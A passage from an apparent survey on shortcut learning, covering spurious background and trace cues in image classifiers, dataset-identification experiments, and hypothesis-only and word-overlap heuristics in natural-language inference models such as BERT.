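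The planted cues in these experiments appeared in every training image. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few images are enough for a network to learn such a cue. They added a small pattern, such as a square in the corner, to between one and several thousand training images of one class, then measured how often adding it to a test image noticeably raised the network's probability for that class. For a pattern of strong random noise, one to three examples among 50,000 or 60,000 produced a clear effect. Accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the effect.

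Natural cues had similar effects. In five of nine trials, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet learned to associate a setting, such as autumn scenery, with one kind of object after ten training photographs. Changing the architecture, the optimizer or the strength of the pattern did not remove the effect in these experiments, and larger networks did not always learn the pattern more easily. This complicates the explanation that transformers do better because they learn more from rare examples, since the same ability could help a network learn a cue that appears in only a few images.

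### One architecture with different training

If the training recipe matters this much, two transformers with the same design should differ in how much they rely on shortcuts. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, tested this on ImageNet. A transformer can process an image with some of its patches missing, so they removed each of the 196 patches in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell:

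influence of patch k = p − p₋ₖ

Here p is the probability with all patches present and p₋ₖ the probability without patch k. ImageNet includes boxes drawn around the objects in many pictures, so Kang and colleagues could compare the influence of patches inside and outside the box:

spuriosity index = average influence outside the box / average influence inside the box

A value above 1 means the average patch outside the box influenced the answer more than the average patch on the object. A second version compares only the most influential patch in each region, so it is better at detecting a small cue such as a watermark.

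Among transformers with the same architecture, the training method substantially affected how much the models relied on patches outside the object. In some ImageNet classes, several differently trained models relied strongly on such patches in many of the same images, often because of watermarks or background features. This is evidence that the data also cause some of this reliance. The index could understate reliance on backgrounds, because removing one patch of a large background, such as water, leaves the rest in place.

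### Where in the network a shortcut forms

Two architectures could rely on a shortcut equally but learn it in different layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, compared two convolutional networks (VGG-11 and ResNet-18), ConvNeXt-T and the small transformer DeiT-Ti. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of CIFAR-10 with a handwritten digit in the corner of the image as the cue. They made a clean version of each dataset, in which the cue was independent of the label, and a skewed version, in which the cue almost always matched the label.

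They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained two copies side by side, one on clean images and one on the same images with the skew. After each training step, they copied selected blocks from one network to the other. The result is a network in which some blocks learned from clean data and the rest learned from skewed data while adapting to them. Comparing its errors with those of the fully clean and fully skewed networks gives two quantities for any set of blocks:

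encoding = errors of the skewed network − errors after replacing these blocks with clean ones

forgetting = errors after giving the clean network these blocks from the skewed one − errors of the clean network

In both cases, the remaining blocks train on their own data and adjust to the change. Suppose the clean network misclassifies 5% of clean test images and the skewed one 25%. If a network with clean early blocks and skewed later ones misclassifies 17%, then 8 of the 20 additional points come from the skewed early blocks encoding the shortcut. If a network with skewed early blocks and clean later ones misclassifies 15%, then 10 points come from the early blocks losing information about the core feature, which clean training of the later blocks could not recover.

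No single block explained the whole effect in any of the four architectures. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deeper layers by forgetting the core feature. The contributions of individual blocks did not add up to the total, so the effect depends on how blocks interact. Dataset and architecture together explained 87% of the variation in where encoding took place. The main factors in forgetting were the optimizer and how often the cue matched the label, which together explained 62% of the variation in fine-tuned networks.

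The transformer and the convolutional networks therefore shared the general pattern, but the details varied by architecture. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that remedies aimed at particular layers, such as freezing some layers during fine-tuning, need to suit both the dataset and the network. The 87% combines dataset and architecture, so it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from architecture alone.

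Zhang and colleagues raised their ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 34% to 78% by retraining only its final layer, on a subset of the training images with equal numbers from each group. The earlier layers must still have carried enough information to recognize most of the birds, even though the network had been using the background.

### The size of the architectural effect

The two Waterbirds studies allow a rough comparison of the effects of architecture and other choices. The scores come from different training procedures, so only the differences within each row are meaningful.

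| Change | Study | Change in worst-group accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best convolutional network to best transformer, ImageNet-1k | Zhang and colleagues | +0.2 |
| Best convolutional network to best transformer, ImageNet-1k | Ghosal and colleagues | −18.2 |
| Best convolutional network to best transformer, ImageNet-21k | Ghosal and colleagues | +8.8 |
| ViT-S to DeiT III-S, the same architecture with another pretraining recipe | Zhang and colleagues | +7.8 |
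| ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt V2-T, both convolutional | Zhang and colleagues | +17.5 |
| Tiny to base transformer, ImageNet-21k | Ghosal and colleagues | +17.6 |
| ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, base transformer | Ghosal and colleagues | +44.7 |
| Standard training to minimizing the loss of the worst group, ResNet-50 | Zhang and colleagues | +43.8 |

Which family relies on shortcuts less depends on the pretraining dataset and the study, and more pretraining data helped every network in the Waterbirds table. The last row shows how much the training objective matters, but its method requires someone to label the background of every training image, which is only possible once the shortcut is known. The results for position cues and ConvNeXt suggest that architecture still affects how much a network relies on shortcuts, but neither family avoided them in any of these experiments.

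The strongest remaining evidence that transformers rely on shortcuts less is their lead after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. Neither study ran the experiment needed to settle whether the architecture causes this lead, which would involve pretraining both families on ImageNet-21k with the same recipe, tuning them equally, and fine-tuning them on the full Waterbirds training set.

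## Recognizing which dataset an image came from

Swapping backgrounds or planting pixels tests whether a network uses a cue that the researcher already has in mind. Researchers can also mix images from several datasets and train a network to name the source of each one, which leaves it free to use any difference between the datasets. If it succeeds on new images, the datasets must have signatures, traces that reveal where an image came from and that people often can't see.

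*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) introduced this test as a game called "Name That Dataset". Torralba and Efros reasoned that unbiased samples of the visual world should be hard to tell apart. They trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier that predates deep learning, on simple descriptions of images from twelve datasets, including ImageNet, Caltech 101, PASCAL 2007 and LabelMe. Its accuracy was well above the 8.3% expected by chance. They also found that models trained on one dataset did poorly on others.

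### Scores on web-scale datasets

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on much larger collections, which researchers had built partly to reduce bias. Most of their experiments used three of these collections, YFCC (100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, an organization that collects web pages). They trained each network on a million images per dataset and tested it on 10,000 others from each, where guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

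| Network | Family | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | convolutional | 77.8% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 83.8% |
| ViT-S | transformer | 82.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 84.7% |
| ConvNeXt with 7,000 parameters | convolutional | 72.4% |

All the full-sized networks except AlexNet, the oldest, score within 2.3 points of one another. The smallest network has about 0.03% as many parameters as the ResNet-50 and still scores far above chance. Twenty researchers who tried the same task averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

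The choice of datasets affects accuracy more than the choice of architecture. Liu and He tested ConvNeXt-T on all 20 combinations of three datasets from a set of six, and its accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. It was lowest for CC, DataComp and LAION. DataComp and LAION both come from Common Crawl, and their makers filtered them in similar ways. A classifier can also distinguish datasets collected by similar procedures. ImageNetV2 is a test set whose makers tried to follow the procedure behind ImageNet's validation set, yet a classifier distinguished the two with 81.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

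### Patterns rather than memorized images

A large network can memorize arbitrary labels, so Liu and He ran a control with three fake datasets, all drawn at random from YFCC. With 10,000 images in each and no data augmentation, the network fitted its training images perfectly but scored about 33% on new ones, the chance level. With 100,000 images in each, it couldn't fit the training set. On the real datasets, accuracy on new images rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training images per dataset to 84.7% with a million. The real datasets must therefore differ in patterns that recur across many images.

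A network can also learn these patterns without dataset labels. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Liu and He trained one on ImageNet, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on its features to identify which of the three datasets an image came from. The classifier reached 76.2% accuracy, although the autoencoder had seen no images from those datasets. Accuracy was 78.4% with an autoencoder trained on the three datasets, and 82.9% when the same architecture was trained end to end on the task. So features learned by filling in images contain most of the information needed to identify the dataset.

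### Removing one kind of information at a time

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, investigated what makes up the signature. They converted the images into forms that each keep some kinds of information and discard others, then trained a new ConvNeXt-T on each form, except captions, for which they used a language model. Their network reached 82.0% accuracy on the original images, slightly less than Liu and He's because it was trained for less time.

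| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Images compressed and rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Depth maps, showing how far away each point is | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| Maps of object categories, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| One-sentence captions | 63.8% |
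| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

These figures can't be added up, because the same difference can appear in several forms. A beach, for example, affects the caption, the depth map and the average colour. But the figures show that the signature includes more than one cue. Even the average colour helps, mainly because YFCC photographs are darker. Cutting the images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffling them hardly reduced accuracy, so the network depends more on local detail than on the layout of the scene.

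The captions are the best evidence that the datasets differ in content, because they are text and contain no pixels. According to Zeng and colleagues, YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has many digital graphics. However, other networks generated the captions and maps, and their output might vary with image quality as well as content.

Zeng and colleagues also suggest that low-level traces matter less than content, since rebuilding the images with an autoencoder lowered accuracy by only 4.6 points. This inference depends on which traces the autoencoder removes. It may well erase faint compression marks, but an enlarged small picture would probably still look blurred afterward.

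### Traces of the original resolution

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) object to reading these scores as differences in content, and blur of this kind is central to their objection. Original image sizes tend to differ between the three datasets. Software resizes all the images to the same number of pixels before training, so the network never receives the original size directly. But enlarging a small image leaves different marks in the pixels than shrinking a large one, and a network can learn to recognize these marks.

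Liu and He had looked for low-level traces by corrupting every training and test image. Accuracy was still 77.3% with added noise, 80.9% with blur and 78.4% after reducing the images to 64 by 64 pixels. They concluded that such traces were not the main cause. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that these corruptions disrupt traces of colour and compression but not of resolution.

They trained a convolutional network, a transformer and a hybrid of the two, and all scored between 84.2% and 86.5% on the three datasets. Each did best on YFCC and worst on DataComp. This similarity is weak evidence that the architectures use the same signature, since a dataset that overlaps with the others would be hard to identify by any method. They also checked the original sizes of the misclassified images, and most fell where the datasets' size ranges overlap.

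Three experiments tested the role of resolution more directly:

1. They generated meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size typical of DataComp, and gave 1,000 of them to each trained network. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. With textures of 640 by 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.

2. They shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224 by 224, which makes the traces of resizing more alike. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points, to between 68% and 72%.

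3. They shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it back to its original size, and subtracted one version from the other. Networks trained only on these differences scored 88% to 89%, better than on the images themselves.

The textures show that resolution alone can sway a network's answer when a picture contains no objects, but not how much weight resolution has in a real photograph. The second experiment removed all fine detail, not just the traces of resizing, and the networks still did about twice as well as chance. The third experiment is less conclusive than its high scores suggest. Subtracting a blurred copy from an image leaves its edges, much as a filter that keeps only high frequencies does, and outlines of objects alone gave 73.2% in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues.

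Saleknia and Sabokrou also propose that more training images help by giving the network a better estimate of each dataset's range of sizes. Their own plots are evidence against this. About 2,000 images were enough to match the full range of sizes in CC almost perfectly, whereas accuracy in Liu and He's experiment kept rising between 10,000 and a million images per dataset. The network may instead need the extra images to learn to detect resizing traces.

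### Can clustering isolate content?

To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou avoid training on dataset labels. They pass each image through DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, and compress its features to 20 numbers. An algorithm then sorts the images into three groups by similarity, and they match the groups to the three datasets in whichever way gives the highest accuracy. That accuracy was 46.95%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With five datasets, it was 31.47%, compared with 20% for guessing. The same procedure recovered the ten object classes of CIFAR-10 with 81.8% accuracy, so it can find categories when they are distinct. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than the classifiers' results suggest.

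The argument depends on DINOv2's features representing content and little else, but Saleknia and Sabokrou's own results show that the features also contain traces of resolution. They enlarged DataComp images with a network that sharpens detail but leaves the content unchanged, then tested whether the original and enlarged versions could be told apart. Clustering the features scored 50.01%, no better than guessing, but a linear classifier on the same frozen features scored 76.61%. DINOv2 learned to give similar features to different crops of the same image, which should make it less sensitive to resolution but did not eliminate the sensitivity.

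The traces are therefore present, but clustering misses them because other differences between images are larger. It could miss differences in content between the datasets for the same reason. Photographs vary mainly by subject, and all three datasets contain people, products and landscapes. If one has more landscapes and another more products, clustering will still group the images by subject, and the groups will match the datasets only loosely.

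A linear classifier trained to identify the dataset from DINOv2's features reached 66.91% accuracy, about 20 points above the clustering result. Some of that gap may come from resolution and some from content, and this experiment can't separate them. Classification from captions reached 63.8% to 66.1%, depending on caption length, which suggests that content accounts for a good part of the gap. Saleknia and Sabokrou varied the number of clusters from two to ten, and the clusters matched the datasets only weakly throughout, but ten clusters are few for the variety of images on the web.

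Both sides are probably partly right. The datasets differ in content by more than clustering detects, and a classifier trained on their images also uses resolution. Repeating the test with images chosen so that all three datasets have the same range of original sizes could help estimate how much each contributes.

### Camera and compression traces

Networks can detect several traces of how an image was processed, including its resolution. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 pretrained image networks, both convolutional and transformer. They processed ImageNet photographs in known ways, for example with six JPEG compression settings, and trained a linear classifier on each network's frozen features to identify the setting. Networks trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, did best, and some exceeded 80% accuracy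 on compression, sharpening and resizing. Networks trained on unlabeled images alone, such as DINOv2, generally did worst.

Camera traces were weaker but still detectable. Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each photograph to hide its subject, then tried to identify which of nine manufacturers made the camera. Accuracy exceeded 20% for every network trained with text and 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing.

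The traces can also mislead a network about content. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a network had to find its partner among other pictures. Some networks that did this almost perfectly fell below 85% when the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the first. They ranked a picture of something else above the matching one because it shared the first photograph's camera type.

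Training seems to matter more than architecture here. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style transformer with random changes to colour and sharpness, its features contained much less information about processing. Architecture may also have some influence, since ConvNeXt networks were the most sensitive among those trained on labelled images. But they also took larger input images than the others, which may have preserved more traces of processing.

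### When a signature becomes a shortcut

In "Name That Dataset", the source is the label, so using the signature is the correct solution. In other tasks, the signature is harmless by itself but becomes a shortcut when a developer pools data from several sources and the label is correlated with the source.

Suppose someone trains a network to tell dogs from cats on 1,000 photographs from website A and 1,000 from website B. A network could ignore the animals, recognize the website, and answer "dog" for A and "cat" for B. Let r be how often it recognizes the website correctly, and s the share of dogs at A, which is also the share of cats at B. If its mistakes about the website don't depend on the animal, then

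accuracy of the source rule = r·s + (1 − r)(1 − s)

| Dogs and cats from A | Dogs and cats from B | Accuracy if r = 100% | Accuracy if r = 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 500 and 500 | 50% | 50% |
| 700 and 300 | 300 and 700 | 70% | 64% |
| 900 and 100 | 100 and 900 | 90% | 78% |
| 1,000 and 0 | 0 and 1,000 | 100% | 85% |

In the first row, the signature is just as easy to recognize as in the others, but it doesn't help the network predict the animal. In the third, if the network always recognizes the website, the rule is right for 90% of the photographs and wrong for every cat from A and every dog from B. A random test split would contain the same proportions, so testing on it wouldn't reveal the problem. On photographs from a third website with equal numbers of dogs and cats, the rule would be right about half the time. The same can happen with images from different hospitals or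 scanners.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested on ImageNet whether such a signature becomes a shortcut. They randomly assigned each of the 1,000 classes one of 22 JPEG settings. They then compressed each training image with its class's setting with a chosen probability, and otherwise with a random one. As this probability rose, a ResNet-50 and two sizes of vision transformer became more sensitive to compression. The ResNet-50 became less accurate on the ordinary test images and more accurate on test images compressed by the same rule as the training images. When the settings were random, the ResNet-50's features contained almost no usable information about compression.

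Networks trained with compression as a clue also became better at encoding traces of resizing, camera manufacturer and lens aperture. After ordinary training, resizing and compression were easy to read from the ResNet-50's early layers but harder to read from the deeper ones. When compression was strongly linked to class during training, both remained easy to read throughout the network. This suggests that networks encode these highly available traces early, then keep or discard them depending on whether they help predict the label.

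Ordinary datasets also contain such links, though much weaker ones. Stojnić and colleagues measured the association between compression settings and classes on a scale from 0 to 1 and found 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. Networks from four families, three of them transformers, were consistently more sensitive to processing and camera traces after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The two datasets also differ in size and number of classes, so the stronger association may not be the only reason. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k also greatly improved accuracy on Waterbirds, so pretraining data that reduces reliance on backgrounds does not necessarily reduce sensitivity to invisible traces.

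In a collection of 40 million web images with camera data, photographs about football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues made three selections from this collection, strengthening the link between camera settings and topic in one, weakening it in another and leaving it unchanged in the third. They then trained networks on each selection to match images with captions. A ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt were all more easily misled by camera type after training on the selection with the strengthened link.

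Random blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey during training reduced these effects. For a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, accuracy changed by 2.7 points depending on whether a test picture shared its compression setting with images of the right class or of other classes. The extra augmentation cut this to 1.4 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9 points. It also raised accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, though part of that gain may have come from blur and colour changes also discouraging reliance on texture and colour. Reducing sensitivity to one trace usually reduced sensitivity to others, in contrast to what Li and colleagues found with watermarks and backgrounds.

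## Word overlap and answer giveaways in natural-language inference

Text datasets also carry traces of how people made them. The best-documented cases come from natural-language inference, in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, contradiction if the premise makes it definitely false, and neutral if the hypothesis might be true. The core feature is the logical relation between the sentences, so a model that looks at only one of them, or only checks how many words they share, is using a shortcut.

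Most of this research uses two large datasets. SNLI has about 550,000 pairs with premises from photograph captions, and MNLI (MultiNLI) has 392,702 training pairs with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources. For both datasets, crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label.

### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

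The hypothesis alone often reveals the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, using only the hypotheses. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs and 53.9% of MNLI's, whereas always giving the most common label would score 34.3% and 35.4%. Two other text classifiers did about as well. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) trained a recurrent network on the hypotheses, which reached 69.0% and 55.5%. Models of quite different design thus reached about the same accuracy without the premise.

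Many answer giveaways come from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the sentences. To write a sentence that must be true, a worker can replace a specific word with a general one, so "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment. Adding a reason or an opinion gives a sentence that might be true, so "because" and "favorite" point to neutral. For contradictions, workers often used "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their sample premise described two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment mentioned animals outdoors.

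Poliak and colleagues measure how strongly a word w gives away a label l by the share of its occurrences that have that label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

The hypothesis-only network did clearly better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten inference datasets tested. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses in only two of these six, SNLI and MNLI, although the relative gains were largest there. On a dataset that software had converted from another language task, the network scored 86.6%, above the best published result, 80.6%, for models that also saw the premise. In another dataset, the makers created non-entailed hypotheses by swapping one word for a poor substitute, which could turn "the way the system works" into "the road the system works". The odd wording of such hypotheses may therefore hint at the label.

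These results show what the datasets offer, but not what a network uses when it sees both sentences. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three networks trained on complete pairs:

| Network | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
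| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

All three networks lost 21 to 30 points on the hard pairs. A network that always matched the hypothesis-only classifier would score 0% on them, so all three also used the premise. Some hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons, such as a doubtful label, so giveaways may not explain the whole drop.

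*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports a test that gave models only the hypothesis after they had trained on complete MNLI pairs. Three pretrained transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, fell to about 35% accuracy, roughly what a model would score by always choosing the most common label, while two recurrent networks scored 37% and 45%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the transformers exploit giveaways less. But a network trained on pairs has never received a hypothesis by itself. If it gives every such input the same label, it will score about 35% however much it uses giveaways in complete pairs.

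Removing the giveaways afterwards is hard. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed pairs and becomes a clue to those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that balancing the clues across labels might work better than deleting examples.

### Three rules based on shared words

Workers also seem to have written some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed pairs have a hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other pairs. Since the three labels are about equally common, about 96% of pairs with complete overlap are entailed (8.8 / (8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2)). This cue depends on both sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can't use it.

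*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) described three rules that a network could learn from such data. Each predicts entailment under a certain condition, and each rule after the first is a special case of the one above it in the table. The last two columns count the MNLI training pairs that support and contradict each rule.

| Rule | Predicts entailment if the hypothesis | Pair for which it fails | Support | Contradict |
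|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

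The overlap rule is right for 89% of the training pairs to which it applies, and the other two rules are right for about 95%. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can learn that this pattern means contradiction, which leaves 128 pairs as evidence against the rule.

Pairs with complete overlap make up only 0.6% of MNLI's training set, so a network may also learn the rule from pairs with partial overlap, which these counts don't include.

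McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for the rules. It contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. For each rule, five templates produce pairs where the rule gives the correct label and five produce pairs where it doesn't. The vocabulary is simple, and every verb occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so unfamiliar words shouldn't cause failures. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment. A network that guessed evenly among its three labels would be right on two thirds of the non-entailed pairs.

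McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. DA, the model listed as DAM in the previous table, matches up words between the sentences by attention and ignores word order. ESIM is recurrent and reads words in sequence. SPINN combines words into phrases by following a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar. BERT is a transformer pretrained on a large body of text. The designs suggest that DA would learn the overlap rule, ESIM the subsequence rule and SPINN the constituent rule, but all of them failed on the counterexamples to all three:

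| Model | MNLI test set | Rule right: overlap | Rule right: subsequence | Rule right: constituent | Rule wrong: overlap | Rule wrong: subsequence | Rule wrong: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

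Sentence difficulty can't explain errors this one-sided. Crowd workers labeled 76% of a sample from HANS correctly, with similar accuracy on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

SPINN's parse trees gave it a small advantage over DA and ESIM on the counterexamples to the subsequence and constituent rules. Part of this advantage may come from answering "entailment" less often, since SPINN did slightly worse than DA and ESIM where the constituent rule gives the right answer. BERT succeeded mainly on a few templates. It scored 39% on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise.

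### Whether the data or the architecture is responsible

McCoy and colleagues find evidence that both training data and architecture affect whether models rely on word-overlap rules. SPINN did better than DA and ESIM after training on the same pairs, so MNLI must contain some information that counts against the rules, and SPINN's design must help it use that information. The evidence for architecture rests on differences of a few points.

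McCoy and colleagues blame the training data, arguing that the networks could have learned more than they did from MNLI. Earlier work had found that BERT was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet the BERT model trained on MNLI never treated swapping the two as a change in meaning. They think it unlikely that brief training on a much smaller dataset erased this ability. They find it more likely that BERT could still tell subjects from objects, but that training on MNLI did little to make it use the distinction.

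Adding 30,000 new pairs, built from the same templates as HANS, increased the training set by about 8% and brought ESIM and BERT to 100% on the counterexamples to all three rules. SPINN scored between 90% and 100%. DA scored 100% for the constituent rule, 74% for subsequence and 26% for overlap, because it ignores word order and so can't distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor".

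The networks might have memorized the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training and tested the networks on those. BERT did well on several. Its accuracy rose from 22% to 98% on pairs such as "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker", although the added data contained no pairs of that kind. They also tested BERT on sentences about comparisons from another dataset, which had different words and structures. Its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

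Training data added to remove one shortcut probably taught all four networks (a word-matching model, a recurrent network, a tree-based network and a transformer) a new one, that a passive premise goes with a particular label. When the added data included passive premises only in non-entailed pairs, all four scored 0% on entailed pairs with passive premises, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". After ordinary training on MNLI, they had scored 95% to 100% on these pairs. When the added data included passive premises only in entailed pairs, all four scored 0% on the non-entailed ones.

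### Runs that differ only in the random seed

The scores in the HANS table come from particular trained networks, and another training run could have scored differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs used the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

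| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, development set | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, overlap rule wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, subsequence rule wrong | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent rule wrong | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On pairs with subject and object swapped, BERT runs scored from 0% to 66%. BERT's earlier score of 0% on these pairs was therefore the worst case rather than a fixed property of the architecture. SPINN's 6% and 11% for the subsequence and constituent rules also fall within BERT's ranges, so its advantage over BERT on the subsequence rule means little. Every BERT run scored higher on the overlap rule than the other three models had (1% to 2%), which suggests that BERT's lead there is real. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen caution that this lead may come from pretraining rather than the transformer design.

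On ordinary MNLI pairs, by contrast, two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, two runs with 84% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on about 73% of pairs, so their error consistency (kappa) was at least about 0.74. All 100 runs were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 pairs, about a third of each run's errors. Some of these pairs seem to be mislabelled, and others have high word overlap but are not entailed. Runs can therefore have a high kappa on ordinary test data and still behave very differently on conflicting examples.

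Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether the runs that use a shortcut also have something in common in their weights. They took two of the 100 networks, with weights θ_A and θ_B, and mixed them in varying proportions:

θ(α) = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B, for α between 0 and 1

At each step they measured the loss L of the mixed network on ordinary MNLI pairs. If the loss stays low all the way, the two networks are linearly connected. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is

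maximum over α of [ L(θ(α)) − (α·L(θ_A) + (1 − α)·L(θ_B)) ]

The five networks that scored worst on counterexamples to the overlap rule were well connected to one another, as were the five that scored best, but barriers tended to separate the two groups. Juneja and colleagues grouped the networks by the height of the barriers between them and found two clusters. A network's position relative to the clusters predicted its HANS score on the overlap rule. The comparison uses no HANS pairs, so the difference between the strategies shows in how the networks behave on ordinary data.

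The cluster that does better on this test also relies on a shortcut. Networks that do well on counterexamples to the constituent rule tend to belong to the other cluster, which relies on overlap. Juneja and colleagues conclude that networks in the smaller cluster treat sentences as unordered sets of words, while those in the larger one take account of grammar but tend to follow the constituent rule. The same pretrained network, fine-tuned on the same data, can therefore learn either shortcut.

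This variation also makes remedies hard to judge. *UNMASK* (2026) introduces a method that automatically searches for shortcuts, then trains a network to rely on them less. A base-sized BERT scored 9.5% on counterexamples to the overlap rule with standard training. The method raised this to 54% and lowered the MNLI score by about one point, but its scores on the counterexamples had a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs. A simpler method that looked only for individual giveaway words scored 40% with a single seed. The 14-point difference could easily be due to chance.

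### Larger models and longer training

Larger models rely less on word overlap, as do models fine-tuned for longer. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the overlap part of HANS after one and six passes through the training data. RoBERTa has essentially the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained with a different procedure and more text. Each figure is the median of six runs.

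| Network | Passes | MNLI | Overlap rule right | Overlap rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT, base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT, large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT, large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa, base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa, base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa, large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
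| RoBERTa, large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

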